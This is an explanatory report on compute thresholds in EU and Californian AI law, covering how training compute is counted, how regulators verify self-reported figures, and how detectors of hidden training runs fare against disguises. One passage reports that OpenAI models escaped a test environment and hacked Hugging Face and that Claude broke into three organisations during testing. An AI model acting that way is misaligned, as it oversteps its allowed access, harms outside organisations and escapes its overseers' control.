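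The disclosure is much less informative about 10^25. "Under 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25, which the EU presumption covers, or 9 × 10^24, which it does not. Kaplan said many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 but gave no lower bound. McCandlish, who supports a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, expects it to bring more Claude models under regulation, which makes sense only if some of them fall between the two thresholds. The number below 10^25 is unknown. In the thread that backslashN started, readers could only guess which Claude models were under 10^26, and other large developers generally keep their totals secret.

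McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic cannot see their figures. If so, a fixed threshold can require a less efficient developer to report a model while exempting a more efficient developer's equally capable one.

Kaplan's remark about public estimates also matters for studies of the link between compute and capability. These studies need a compute figure for every model, and for closed models outsiders usually have to estimate it. Suppose the estimates for recent frontier models were three times too high, while those for models from two years earlier were right. The sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues calculated would then have been about tenfold. The threefold error is invented, but if outsiders do overestimate the newest models' compute, they underestimate how fast methods are improving.

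### Capability that the count misses

Several techniques change how much capability a developer gets from each counted operation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), written while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, examines four of them and proposes a legal remedy for each. The four do not include reinforcement learning, which has since become perhaps the most important.

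The EU and California both count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but an operation used for it may add far more or far less capability than one used for pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

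The test settings differed between models, so small gaps on that index mean little. But Ho and colleagues also rate o3 0.42 higher than GPT-4.5 on their scale, slightly more than a tenfold increase in compute would add at their average value of k.

Pistillo and Villalobos cite three model families in which fine-tuning raised scores on particular tasks using less than a tenth of the original training compute. General ability usually changes little. They estimate that it improves by about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute, so they recommended that the United States count fine-tuning that uses more than 15%, whereas California counts all fine-tuning.

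A new model can gain abilities from the training of an older one. Distillation is the best-known form of this model reuse. In kickstarting and reincarnation, two related methods from reinforcement learning, the new model starts by imitating the older one or building on what it has learned, then improves through its own practice. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that model reuse can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency calculation because the compute of the final run doesn't reflect everything that went into such a model.

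In **model expansion**, a developer enlarges a trained model, for instance by adding layers, and continues training it instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train a new model of that size.

Training compute excludes the computation a model performs when it is used. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first generates 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about 10^16, a hundred times as many, and often answers better. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that increasing computation at the time of use by a factor of 100 to 1,000, above the level they call compute-optimal, usually substitutes for about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, it can substitute for an even larger increase.

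| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2% better performance at 14.4% of the original compute | Count it in the United States once it exceeds 15% of the original |
| Model reuse | Saves up to about tenfold | Allow for the saving when calculating the total |
| Model expansion | Saves 20% to 76% | Count expansion and allow for the saving |
| Computation at the time of use | 100 to 1,000 times more saves about 100-fold in training; for mathematics and coding, 10^5 to 10^6 times more saves 1,000- to 10,000-fold | Take it into account alongside training compute |

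The remedies would base the threshold on estimated equivalent capability instead of a count of operations. That is closer to what regulators care about, but the estimates are too imprecise for a legal boundary. For example, if expansion saved 20% of the compute, an expanded model with a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to one trained from scratch with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. If expansion saved 76%, the equivalent would be 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the savings figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure them.

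The Commission's guidelines, which came out later, avoid such multipliers. They handle expansion more simply, by counting the compute used to train any existing weights that a provider builds into its model. For distillation, they do not count the compute used to train the parent model.

Computation at the time of use is the hardest kind to include in any count, because users often choose the amount for each question after the model is released. The same model could be above a combined threshold in one setting and below it in another. A regulator could set a standard amount of reasoning and classify every model on that basis, but it would have to revise the amount often, and testing the model's performance directly might work just as well.

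### Hooker's objection and the first filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had written were short-sighted and likely to fail. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the complaint that many improvements "dramatically improve performance but are currently completely ignored by compute thresholds". They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that a threshold encourages providers to optimise models to fall below it without making them safer.

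Heim and Koessler gave the usual answer at the time, that a compute threshold is only a first filter. Erben and colleagues likewise defend compute, despite its faults, as the best proxy available before deployment.

Hooker's description of the technology has mostly held up since then. Reasoning models improved through reinforcement learning and longer computation at the time of use, and some leading models turned out to have been trained with less than 10^26 operations. Whether this makes the laws fail depends on what happens to the models that the compute thresholds miss.

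It is acceptable for a filter to flag too many models, but not to miss a dangerous one unless there is another way to catch it. The EU has another way, because the Commission can designate a capable model below 10^25, although it has to notice the model first. California's definition of a frontier model has no such alternative, so it excludes any model below 10^26, however capable. The filter argument is therefore a reasonable defence of the EU's presumption but a weak defence of California's definition.

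A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful for identifying the most capable models over time, because increasingly capable models fall below it. According to Ho and colleagues, better methods alone add about 0.3 a year to a model's capability at constant compute. At that rate, the most capable models below a fixed threshold would improve in two years by roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

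Hooker's critique leaves a practical problem unsolved, because a regulator that stopped using compute would still need something it could measure before the model is finished, when some of the duties already apply.

### The newest leaders, or a fixed level of capability?

Erben and colleagues ask whether a threshold is meant for learning "what is coming down the pipeline" or for covering all models at a particular level of capability. They favour using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The AI Act supports this approach by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models.

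The 10^25 threshold seems to have picked out the most capable models at first. At the end of 2024, around 20 models exceeded 10^25 and none was known to exceed 10^26, according to the Epoch AI estimates that Pistillo and Villalobos cite. Given Kaplan's disclosure, a few of those estimates may have been too high, so the count is somewhat uncertain.

General progress in training methods has a limited effect on how well compute identifies the most capable models, because the leading developers also use the new methods and can still outspend everyone else. A leader that needs much less compute than its rivals is a bigger problem. A threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest runs can still capture a leader ten times as efficient as the others, which is equivalent to a head start of about 15 months at the central rate of progress. A threshold close to the largest runs leaves almost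 no room for such an advantage, so a threshold of 10^26 can miss models that advance the frontier.

Distillation is also less of a problem for a regulator trying to identify the most capable models. A distilled model usually has a stronger parent model, which is the one the regulator most wants to know about. This reasoning fails if the company uses the parent only internally and the law does not cover internal use.

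A regulator that wants to cover every model at a fixed level of capability has to account for the full drop in the compute needed to reach that level. The table starts from a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP and reduces the compute sixfold each year, with H100 rental held at its average price for October 2026.

| Years later | FLOP needed | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | $19 million |
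| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | $3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | $530,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | $89,000 |

To keep covering models with a given capability, the threshold would have to fall about 200-fold in three years. By then it would also cover university groups, small firms, and many specialised or badly trained models that used that much compute but lacked the capability. It would no longer have the advantage of applying only to companies that can afford to comply. Regulators would also have to consider every distilled model, whether or not they already knew about its parent model.

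California once considered a definition based on a fixed level of capability instead of a fixed amount of compute. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of Senate Bill 1047, a vetoed predecessor of the current law, also covered models trained with enough compute that developers could expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Equal performance would have been measured by benchmarks. Such a rule stays current as methods improve, but developers must predict a model's test results before training to know whether the law applies. The legislature removed the wording before passing the bill.

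The case for a fixed level is strongest for abilities that do lasting harm. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon does not become safe just because a more capable one exists. It may become less dangerous if vaccines, screening of DNA orders or other defences improve, and Erben and colleagues give this kind of adaptation as a reason a threshold might rise over time. Training compute does not measure a model's ability to help make such a weapon or the strength of the defences against it.

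## Who checks the compute figure that a developer reports?

In both the EU and the United States, the developer calculates the first compute figure that a regulator sees. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand the evidence behind that figure and fine a company that gives a misleading answer. None of the Commission's publicly known actions so far has concerned a compute figure.

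The American survey of January 2024 also depended on developers' own answers, as the proposed quarterly reports would have. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU act, the American order and the UK's voluntary model testing. Ansari found that all three relied on self-reported compute, and that none had an independent technical way to confirm a total or detect an undisclosed training run.

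### From the cluster's logs to the AI Office

A developer calculates the compute figure from its internal records: logs of which chips ran and for how long, invoices from cloud companies, the model's size and the number of training tokens. If the total is below 10^25 FLOP, the developer does not normally share it outside the company.

| Stage | What the AI Office sees | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
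| Internal records | Nothing, unless it asks | That the records are complete and include rented chips |
| Estimate | Nothing, if the provider arrives at a total below 10^25 | The provider's choice of what to leave out, such as failed experiments |
| Notification | The total, to two significant figures, and the method | The chip-hours, utilisation or token counts behind the total |
| Technical documentation | The computing resources used, if it asks for the file | That the file matches the internal records |
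| Code of practice's documentation form | The total, the method, the training time and the energy used, if it asks for the form | That the provider filled in each field correctly |

The form in the last row gives providers that follow the code of practice a standard layout for the technical documentation. It includes the length of training in chip-days as well as calendar days, which lets the AI Office redo the hardware-based estimate. If a provider enters 300,000 H100-days, that comes to about 1.03 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, but only 7.7 × 10^24 at 30%. The office would need to know the utilisation to tell whether the model is above the threshold, and it would have to get that figure from the provider too.

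Comparing the fields can therefore expose a careless mistake that makes the numbers inconsistent, but not deliberate deception, because a company trying to deceive the office would make sure its numbers agreed.

### What the Commission can demand

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but Article 88 lets national authorities ask it to use its powers.

The European Commission's most useful power for checking compute is the information request. *Article 91* of the act allows it to ask a provider for its technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That seems broad enough to cover job logs, cloud invoices and token counts. The request must specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for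 the reply.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request access through an API, the interface through which other software uses a model, or by other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and anything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity.

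Access to the model would settle only part of a dispute about compute. An evaluator with the weights can count the parameters, which supplies P in the formula 6 × P × D. But the weights don't show how many tokens the model trained on (D), how much synthetic data the developer discarded or how many attempts the model generated during reinforcement learning. The hosting infrastructure runs the finished model and may be a different cluster from the one that trained it. The Commission would mostly depend on information requests for the history of the training run.

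An evaluation can make the compute figure less important, though. If a provider reported 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that matched the most advanced models in an evaluation, the Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk without proving that the figure was wrong.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a provider meet its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article does not mention the duty to notify, but the Commission hardly needs it there because it can designate an unnotified model on its own initiative. In urgent cases, the Commission can also block a release before it opens formal proceedings. This requires an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, so a doubtful compute figure would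 not be enough by itself.

The European Commission can fine providers under Article 101 of the AI Act. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for providers with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can reopen a case if it based its decision to close it on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

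The grace period for older models also delays these powers until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### Records that cloud companies hold

A cloud company's billing records would be better evidence of a developer's chip use than the developer's own logs, because the cloud company has less reason to understate the total. Ansari considers billing data usable for monitoring today, although it leaves out chips that developers own, and no cloud company can see what a customer rents elsewhere.

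None of the four enforcement articles gives the Commission direct access to outside records of a developer's compute use. Article 91 requests go to the model's provider, and Article 101 allows fines only on providers. The Commission can ask a developer for its cloud invoices, but a dishonest developer could hand over one cloud company's invoices and withhold another's. A developer that trains on its own chips in its own data centres, as Google does, may have no outside invoices.

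A cloud company could volunteer its records, but it would risk losing a very large customer and would have little control over who saw them. Under the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings accepts that the Commission may disclose them under its rules on access to the file. This can include showing unredacted versions to the accused company's outside lawyers and experts. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has asked for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information. Its request concerns a parallel set of rules for AI systems, but the same problem arises for models.

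The AI Office has wider powers over some AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces a provision that gives the office all the powers of a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale are safe. In general EU product law, those powers include unannounced inspections. The office's powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75* shows. But the compute threshold applies to the model, so it is doubtful that the office could use an inspection of a chatbot to obtain the model's training logs.

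American law is stronger on this point because the inspection powers in the Defense Production Act extend beyond a model's developer, though there is no public record of officials using them to check a compute figure.

### False figures, honest errors and missing notifications

The Commission can fine a provider for supplying misleading information, which Article 101 lists separately from breaches of the act's other rules. It would not have to show that a false figure hid a dangerous model, or even one above the threshold. Article 101 mentions misleading information alongside failure to answer an information request, so it most clearly covers replies to those requests. If a provider put a false figure in an ordinary notification, the Commission might instead treat it as a breach of the notification rules. In either case, it can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

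If a provider knows that its model's true total is 1.1 × 10^25 operations but answers an information request with 9 × 10^24, the reply is intentionally false. This is hard to prove because the best evidence is in the provider's own logs.

Another provider might arrive at the same 9 × 10^24 by a careful, documented estimate. The true total is within 30% of that figure, which meets the accuracy standard in the Commission's guidelines, so there is probably nothing to punish. The model is still above the threshold, however, and the extra duties apply once the error is discovered, arguably from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If a provider mistakenly halved its total by using the wrong peak speed for its number format, the Commission could reasonably call that negligent.

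If a provider does not notify the Commission about a model, the Commission has no compute figure to check. It also cannot tell from the missing notification whether the provider is hiding the model, has miscounted its compute or believes the act does not apply. The Commission can designate the model once it learns that the model exists, but whether it can also fine the provider depends on why the provider did not notify it.

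Deliberate understatement is harder to punish because providers can choose how they estimate compute. To show that a provider picked the lower of two defensible estimates in bad faith, the Commission would need evidence such as an internal message in which staff admitted that the higher one was better.

### The first four months

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that the office expects providers to have already checked whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk. This is the closest that any published account of the requests comes to discussing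 compute.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they protect their models and physical infrastructure from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said not every provider had received the request because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

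The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Auditing training records would leave them less time for testing what the models can do, which arguably matters more for safety.

Outsiders can also bring problems to the office. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes the three channels that opened alongside the new powers:

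- a complaint tool, through which any person or company can report a suspected breach that falls within the AI Office's exclusive remit;
- a channel for companies that build on someone else's model and think its provider has not met its obligations;
- a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers.

The whistleblower tool is the most promising one for checking reported compute, because the engineers who schedule jobs on a cluster could use it. California's AI law may not protect those engineers.

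Since the summer, the Commission has focused on incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic later reported that Claude had broken into three organisations during testing. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

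*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists further questions asked in November: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. By early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

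None of these accounts mentions the AI Office asking about training compute. The requests are confidential, so it may have asked privately. But the public dispute over the incidents is about whether the act covers a model still in testing, not the size of the training run.

Some critics think the Commission is too passive. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. In November, several civil-society groups, two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. In Uuk's summary, they argued that the act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute. Industry has pushed in the opposite direction. *Consultation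 on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, asked for "significant improvements" to the draft enforcement procedure.

### How far self-reporting can be trusted

Self-reporting adds little work for developers, because they calculate their compute anyway. To recalculate every total, a regulator would need engineers on site or copies of very large logs. The AI Office doesn't have the staff for this, and most of the effort would go into models whose status nobody disputes.

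It also limits how many people see commercially sensitive data. Competitors could use compute totals, together with chip and token counts, to learn a good deal about how a model was built and what the next one might cost. Publishing these figures would let outsiders find errors, but it would also expose company secrets that the act is meant to protect.

There are also few companies to watch, and they cannot easily hide the release of a leading model. But understating how much compute went into one has become easier. Since Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models, a surprisingly low figure is no longer implausible, and a journalist's higher estimate is weak evidence against it.

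The threat of a fine should keep most large companies honest. Suppose the extra duties would cost a provider €1.5 million, an invented figure that doesn't much affect the comparison. A provider with a turnover below €500 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, so on money alone, hiding the model would pay if the chance of a full fine were below 10%. With a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, and hiding the model would pay only if that chance were below 0.25%. This would be a foolish risk for a big company, because many employees know roughly how large a training run was and any of them could report it.

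The companies with the most reason to understate their compute are those just above the threshold, and they are not the biggest ones. A smaller company faces a lower maximum fine and less attention from journalists, and near the threshold it can attribute an understated figure to the wide margin of error. Self-reporting therefore seems adequate for most of the models that matter most, but poor for models so close to the threshold that the exact figure decides whether they cross it.

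The Commission could improve on this without new powers. At present, a provider that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^24 operations reports nothing, so it makes no statement that could be false. If the AI Office sent every known provider of a large general-purpose model an Article 91 request for its total and the method behind it, each would have to answer and could be fined if the answer were wrong. The office has already written to more than 30 companies about copyright, so the number of letters should not be an obstacle. The requests would make it riskier to stay silent near the threshold, though they would not prove any figure correct.

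An Article 91 request would be much less useful for undeclared training runs, because it has to go to the provider of a general-purpose model. On a narrow reading of Recital 97, which gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes, a company that keeps a very large model for its own research is not such a provider.

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may test that reading. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes from testing, which legal experts have doubted. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts accept it, the Commission would have a better argument for asking about the compute behind models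 that are not yet on sale, but it would still have to know that such a model existed. Under rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk by at least a simple majority vote, but its members would first need some evidence that the model exists, for example from an employee or an incident.

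## Could existing records show that a reported figure is wrong?

Existing records can show that a reported compute figure is wrong if it is off by a large factor. When a developer rents its chips, the records can also show the maximum amount of computation it could have done. They are much weaker evidence when the figure is near the threshold, and weaker still when a company trains on its own chips.

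Erben and colleagues treat checking a declared amount and finding an undeclared run as separate tasks. The regulator can question a declared number and the method behind it. If nobody has declared the run, it must look for companies that could have carried out a large run and then ask whether they did.

### Checking the figures for DeepSeek-V3

The cheapest check on a declared amount compares two estimates of the same run, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, makes a good test case because its developer published the inputs for both. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture-based formula gives:

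6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a variant of the H100 with some functions slowed to comply with regulations. A later paper from the company, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), lists the reductions as slower links between chips and slower 64-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit peak should therefore be the H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, with no idle time, the chips would have performed:

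2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The first figure is 35% of the second, a normal utilisation for a language model. The two sets of numbers agree, and they put the model at about a third of the EU threshold.

However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process at twice the peak 16-bit rate. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, including the later stages. That is at most 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP at the 16-bit peak, just under the 10^25 threshold, but up to 2.0 × 10^25 at the 8-bit peak. The chip-hours alone therefore don't quite rule out a total above the threshold, but the chips would have had to sustain just over half of their 8-bit peak, about three times the rate that the architecture-based estimate implies.

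The Commission's rules might also add to DeepSeek's total, because they count computation used to generate private training data. During post-training, the company trained DeepSeek-V3 on such data, generated by one of its R1 reasoning models. This is unlikely to bring the total up to 10^25. If the R1 model also used 37 billion parameters per token, it would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens, six times the pre-training data, to reach that figure.

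### Why agreement is weak evidence

DeepSeek supplied all of these inputs. Outsiders can count the parameters because the weights are public, but they have to rely on the company's figures for tokens and chip-hours.

Suppose another developer trained an identical model on 45 trillion tokens, using 8.1 million chip-hours and 10^25 FLOP. If it divided the tokens and chip-hours by three before reporting them, its figures would match DeepSeek's, and the implied utilisation would still be 35%. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek did this, but the comparison would not detect such a change. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect fraudulent reporting.

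Comparing estimates from the two methods can catch mistakes and clumsy lies, but the tolerance has to be wide because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. The study would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, which leaves gaps between twofold and tenfold ambiguous. A provider whose true total was 4 × 10^25 could lower one estimate to 9 × 10^24 and leave the other alone, and the gap would be only about 4.4-fold. The AI Office would do better to ask for the underlying inputs whenever the gap exceeds twofold, without alleging non-compliance at that point.

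A regulator could make a third estimate from energy use. Providers must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which can be converted into chip-hours. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, drew 1.3 kilowatts, 9 gigawatt-hours would correspond to about 7 million chip-hours. The provider supplies this figure too, but the regulator could check it against an electricity bill, which comes from another company, or an environmental report, which may have been published before anyone had a reason to adjust it. A bill for a whole site, however, also covers everything else that ran there.

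Earlier experiments cause a similar problem. DeepSeek's published chip-hours cover only the official training and leave out earlier research, such as its tests of 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The European Commission's guidelines allow developers to exclude such experiments because they help only through what people learn from them. As a result, a developer's chips will normally have done more work than its declared totals show, and a dishonest developer can explain a suspicious surplus as research.

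### What outside sources can add

A regulator that doesn't want to rely on the developer has five main sources that need no new chips.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who would have to share data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | The most computation a customer could have done on rented chips | Chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere | Cloud companies |
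| Identification of large customers | Who is behind accounts large enough for a big run | Developers with their own data centres | Cloud companies |
| Registers of large clusters | Who could train a large model | Whether they did, and runs spread over small sites | Cluster owners and chip sellers |
| Power use | Whether a site shows a pattern typical of training | Which model it is and how large the run was | Site owners or electricity companies |
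| Benchmark results | Released models that seem too good for their declared compute | Models that stay inside the company | Nobody, if outsiders can test the model |

### What cloud companies already record

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed people at six of them. The companies already record who their customers are, what hardware each one rents and for how many hours. They also track power consumption and network traffic to keep their clusters running, and some record how busy each chip is. By design, the companies generally can't inspect a customer's code or data.

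Billing records are the most useful for checking a declared total, because a customer can hardly alter them. A cloud company can estimate the compute used by multiplying the number of rented chips by the rental time, the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation. It can improve the estimate with measurements from the chips, such as counts of executed instructions. Heim, Fist and colleagues call this compute accounting. If the company doesn't know what the customer was running, either method gives only an upper bound for any single training run, since the same chips may also have served users or run experiments.

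An upper bound is most informative when it is low. A customer that rented 5 million H100-hours from all sources could have performed about 7 × 10^24 16-bit operations at 40% utilisation, so a declaration below 10^25 is believable. For a company that rented 100 million chip-hours and runs a popular chatbot, the bound is about 1.4 × 10^26, which is consistent with almost any declaration.

Cloud records would probably not have helped with DeepSeek-V3. The company refers to the 2,048 chips as its own cluster, and its report assumes a rental price only to work out the cost. Google also trains in its own data centres. Other developers rent from companies with a stake in their success, as OpenAI has from Microsoft and Anthropic has from Amazon. Heim, Fist and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest that regulators may need to inspect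 data centres directly when companies own their chips.

A developer can also divide a run among several cloud companies. If it does half of a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run with one company and then moves the partly trained model to another, each company sees only 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim, Fist and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to look at the rate of computation as well as the total. Renting 10,000 H100s for two weeks stays below the threshold, but a cluster of that size could cross it in a month, so the cloud company could ask the customer about the run.

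They also argue that splitting is impractical when a threshold is just above existing models. The next generation typically needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten large cloud companies to keep each share below the threshold. This argument was reasonable for 10^26 in early 2024, but it is much less convincing for 10^25 today, when a developer slightly above the threshold needs only two companies and a chip budget of about $20 million.

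### Telling training from other work

Working out the size of one training run from a customer's total requires separating training from everything else, which is called workload classification. Large training runs tend to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Answering users' questions produces a more irregular pattern.

Heim, Fist and colleagues outline a procedure for cloud companies:

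1. List the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model efficiently.
2. Run or simulate known workloads on them and record the resulting measurements.
3. Use these examples to set simple thresholds or train a classifier.
4. Ask customers who rent such configurations what they intend to run, compare the answers with the classifier's results, and follow up on doubtful cases.

The usual evidence that this can work is a 95% accuracy figure from research on a labelled set of more than 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) presented the set in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* to help computing centres run more efficiently, not to detect rule-breaking. Ansari describes the 95% as accuracy in identifying AI training, but Heim, Fist and colleagues describe the task as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model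 designs, which may not be the same thing.

Heim, Fist and colleagues give three reasons why the result may not carry over to commercial clusters. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use. They tested few types and sizes of hardware. And a 5% error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator. If a cloud company screened 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were reportable training runs, then with 5% errors in both directions it would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs along with about 50 jobs that were not reportable.

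None of this involved customers trying to hide. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested how well classifiers withstand deliberate evasion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) did so two months later. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second over 1,404 test runs. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work.

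The researchers then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to detect them. The disguises included slowing the chips down, mixing training with inference and imitating cryptocurrency mining. To test whether the classifier could recognize an unfamiliar disguise, they left each of the 20 families of disguise out of its training examples in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted families was still above 90%, but detection fell below 90% for five of them, and the classifier did much worse on the hardest cases.

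These results are encouraging for cloud companies, which control the machines that take the measurements. A developer that owns its chips could falsify the readings unless something in the hardware prevented it. The tests also used at most eight chips at a time and averaged about five minutes of chip time each, so they don't show how the method performs on a run that uses 10,000 chips for a month.

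The EU's count of training compute includes work that looks like ordinary inference, such as generating private synthetic data or writing attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. Those attempts may take up most of the computation in reinforcement learning. Even a perfect detector of training could therefore miss much of the total that a provider has to declare. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed two related problems: determining from cloud data whether a run exceeds a compute threshold without invading customers' privacy, and making classifiers hard to game. Rahman and Tajdari have made progress on the second, but their classifier does not measure the size of a run.

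### Reading the power meter

Electricity use is harder to hide than chip readings because a regulator can measure it from outside the machines. But ordinary electricity bills show only that a site uses a lot of power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought it would probably be difficult to classify chip activity from power use alone if a government was trying to conceal that activity.

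Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) are more optimistic in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a typical training run, all the chips compute together and then exchange results, so the site's power demand rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down. The paper's software tracks it with a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. The software needs a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second.

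In simulations with an operator that wasn't hiding anything, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. The most effective, varying how much work the chips did between model updates, hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the software still caught 87% of the runs over a full day.

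In an experiment with a very small language model, the most effective disguise also required 93% more compute to reach the same loss. If that held for a run of 10^25 operations, hiding it would add about $18 million to the chip rental at October 2026 prices, which is a lot to pay to avoid testing and paperwork. Batteries between the chips and the meter could be a cheaper way to smooth out the signal, but the researchers did not test them.

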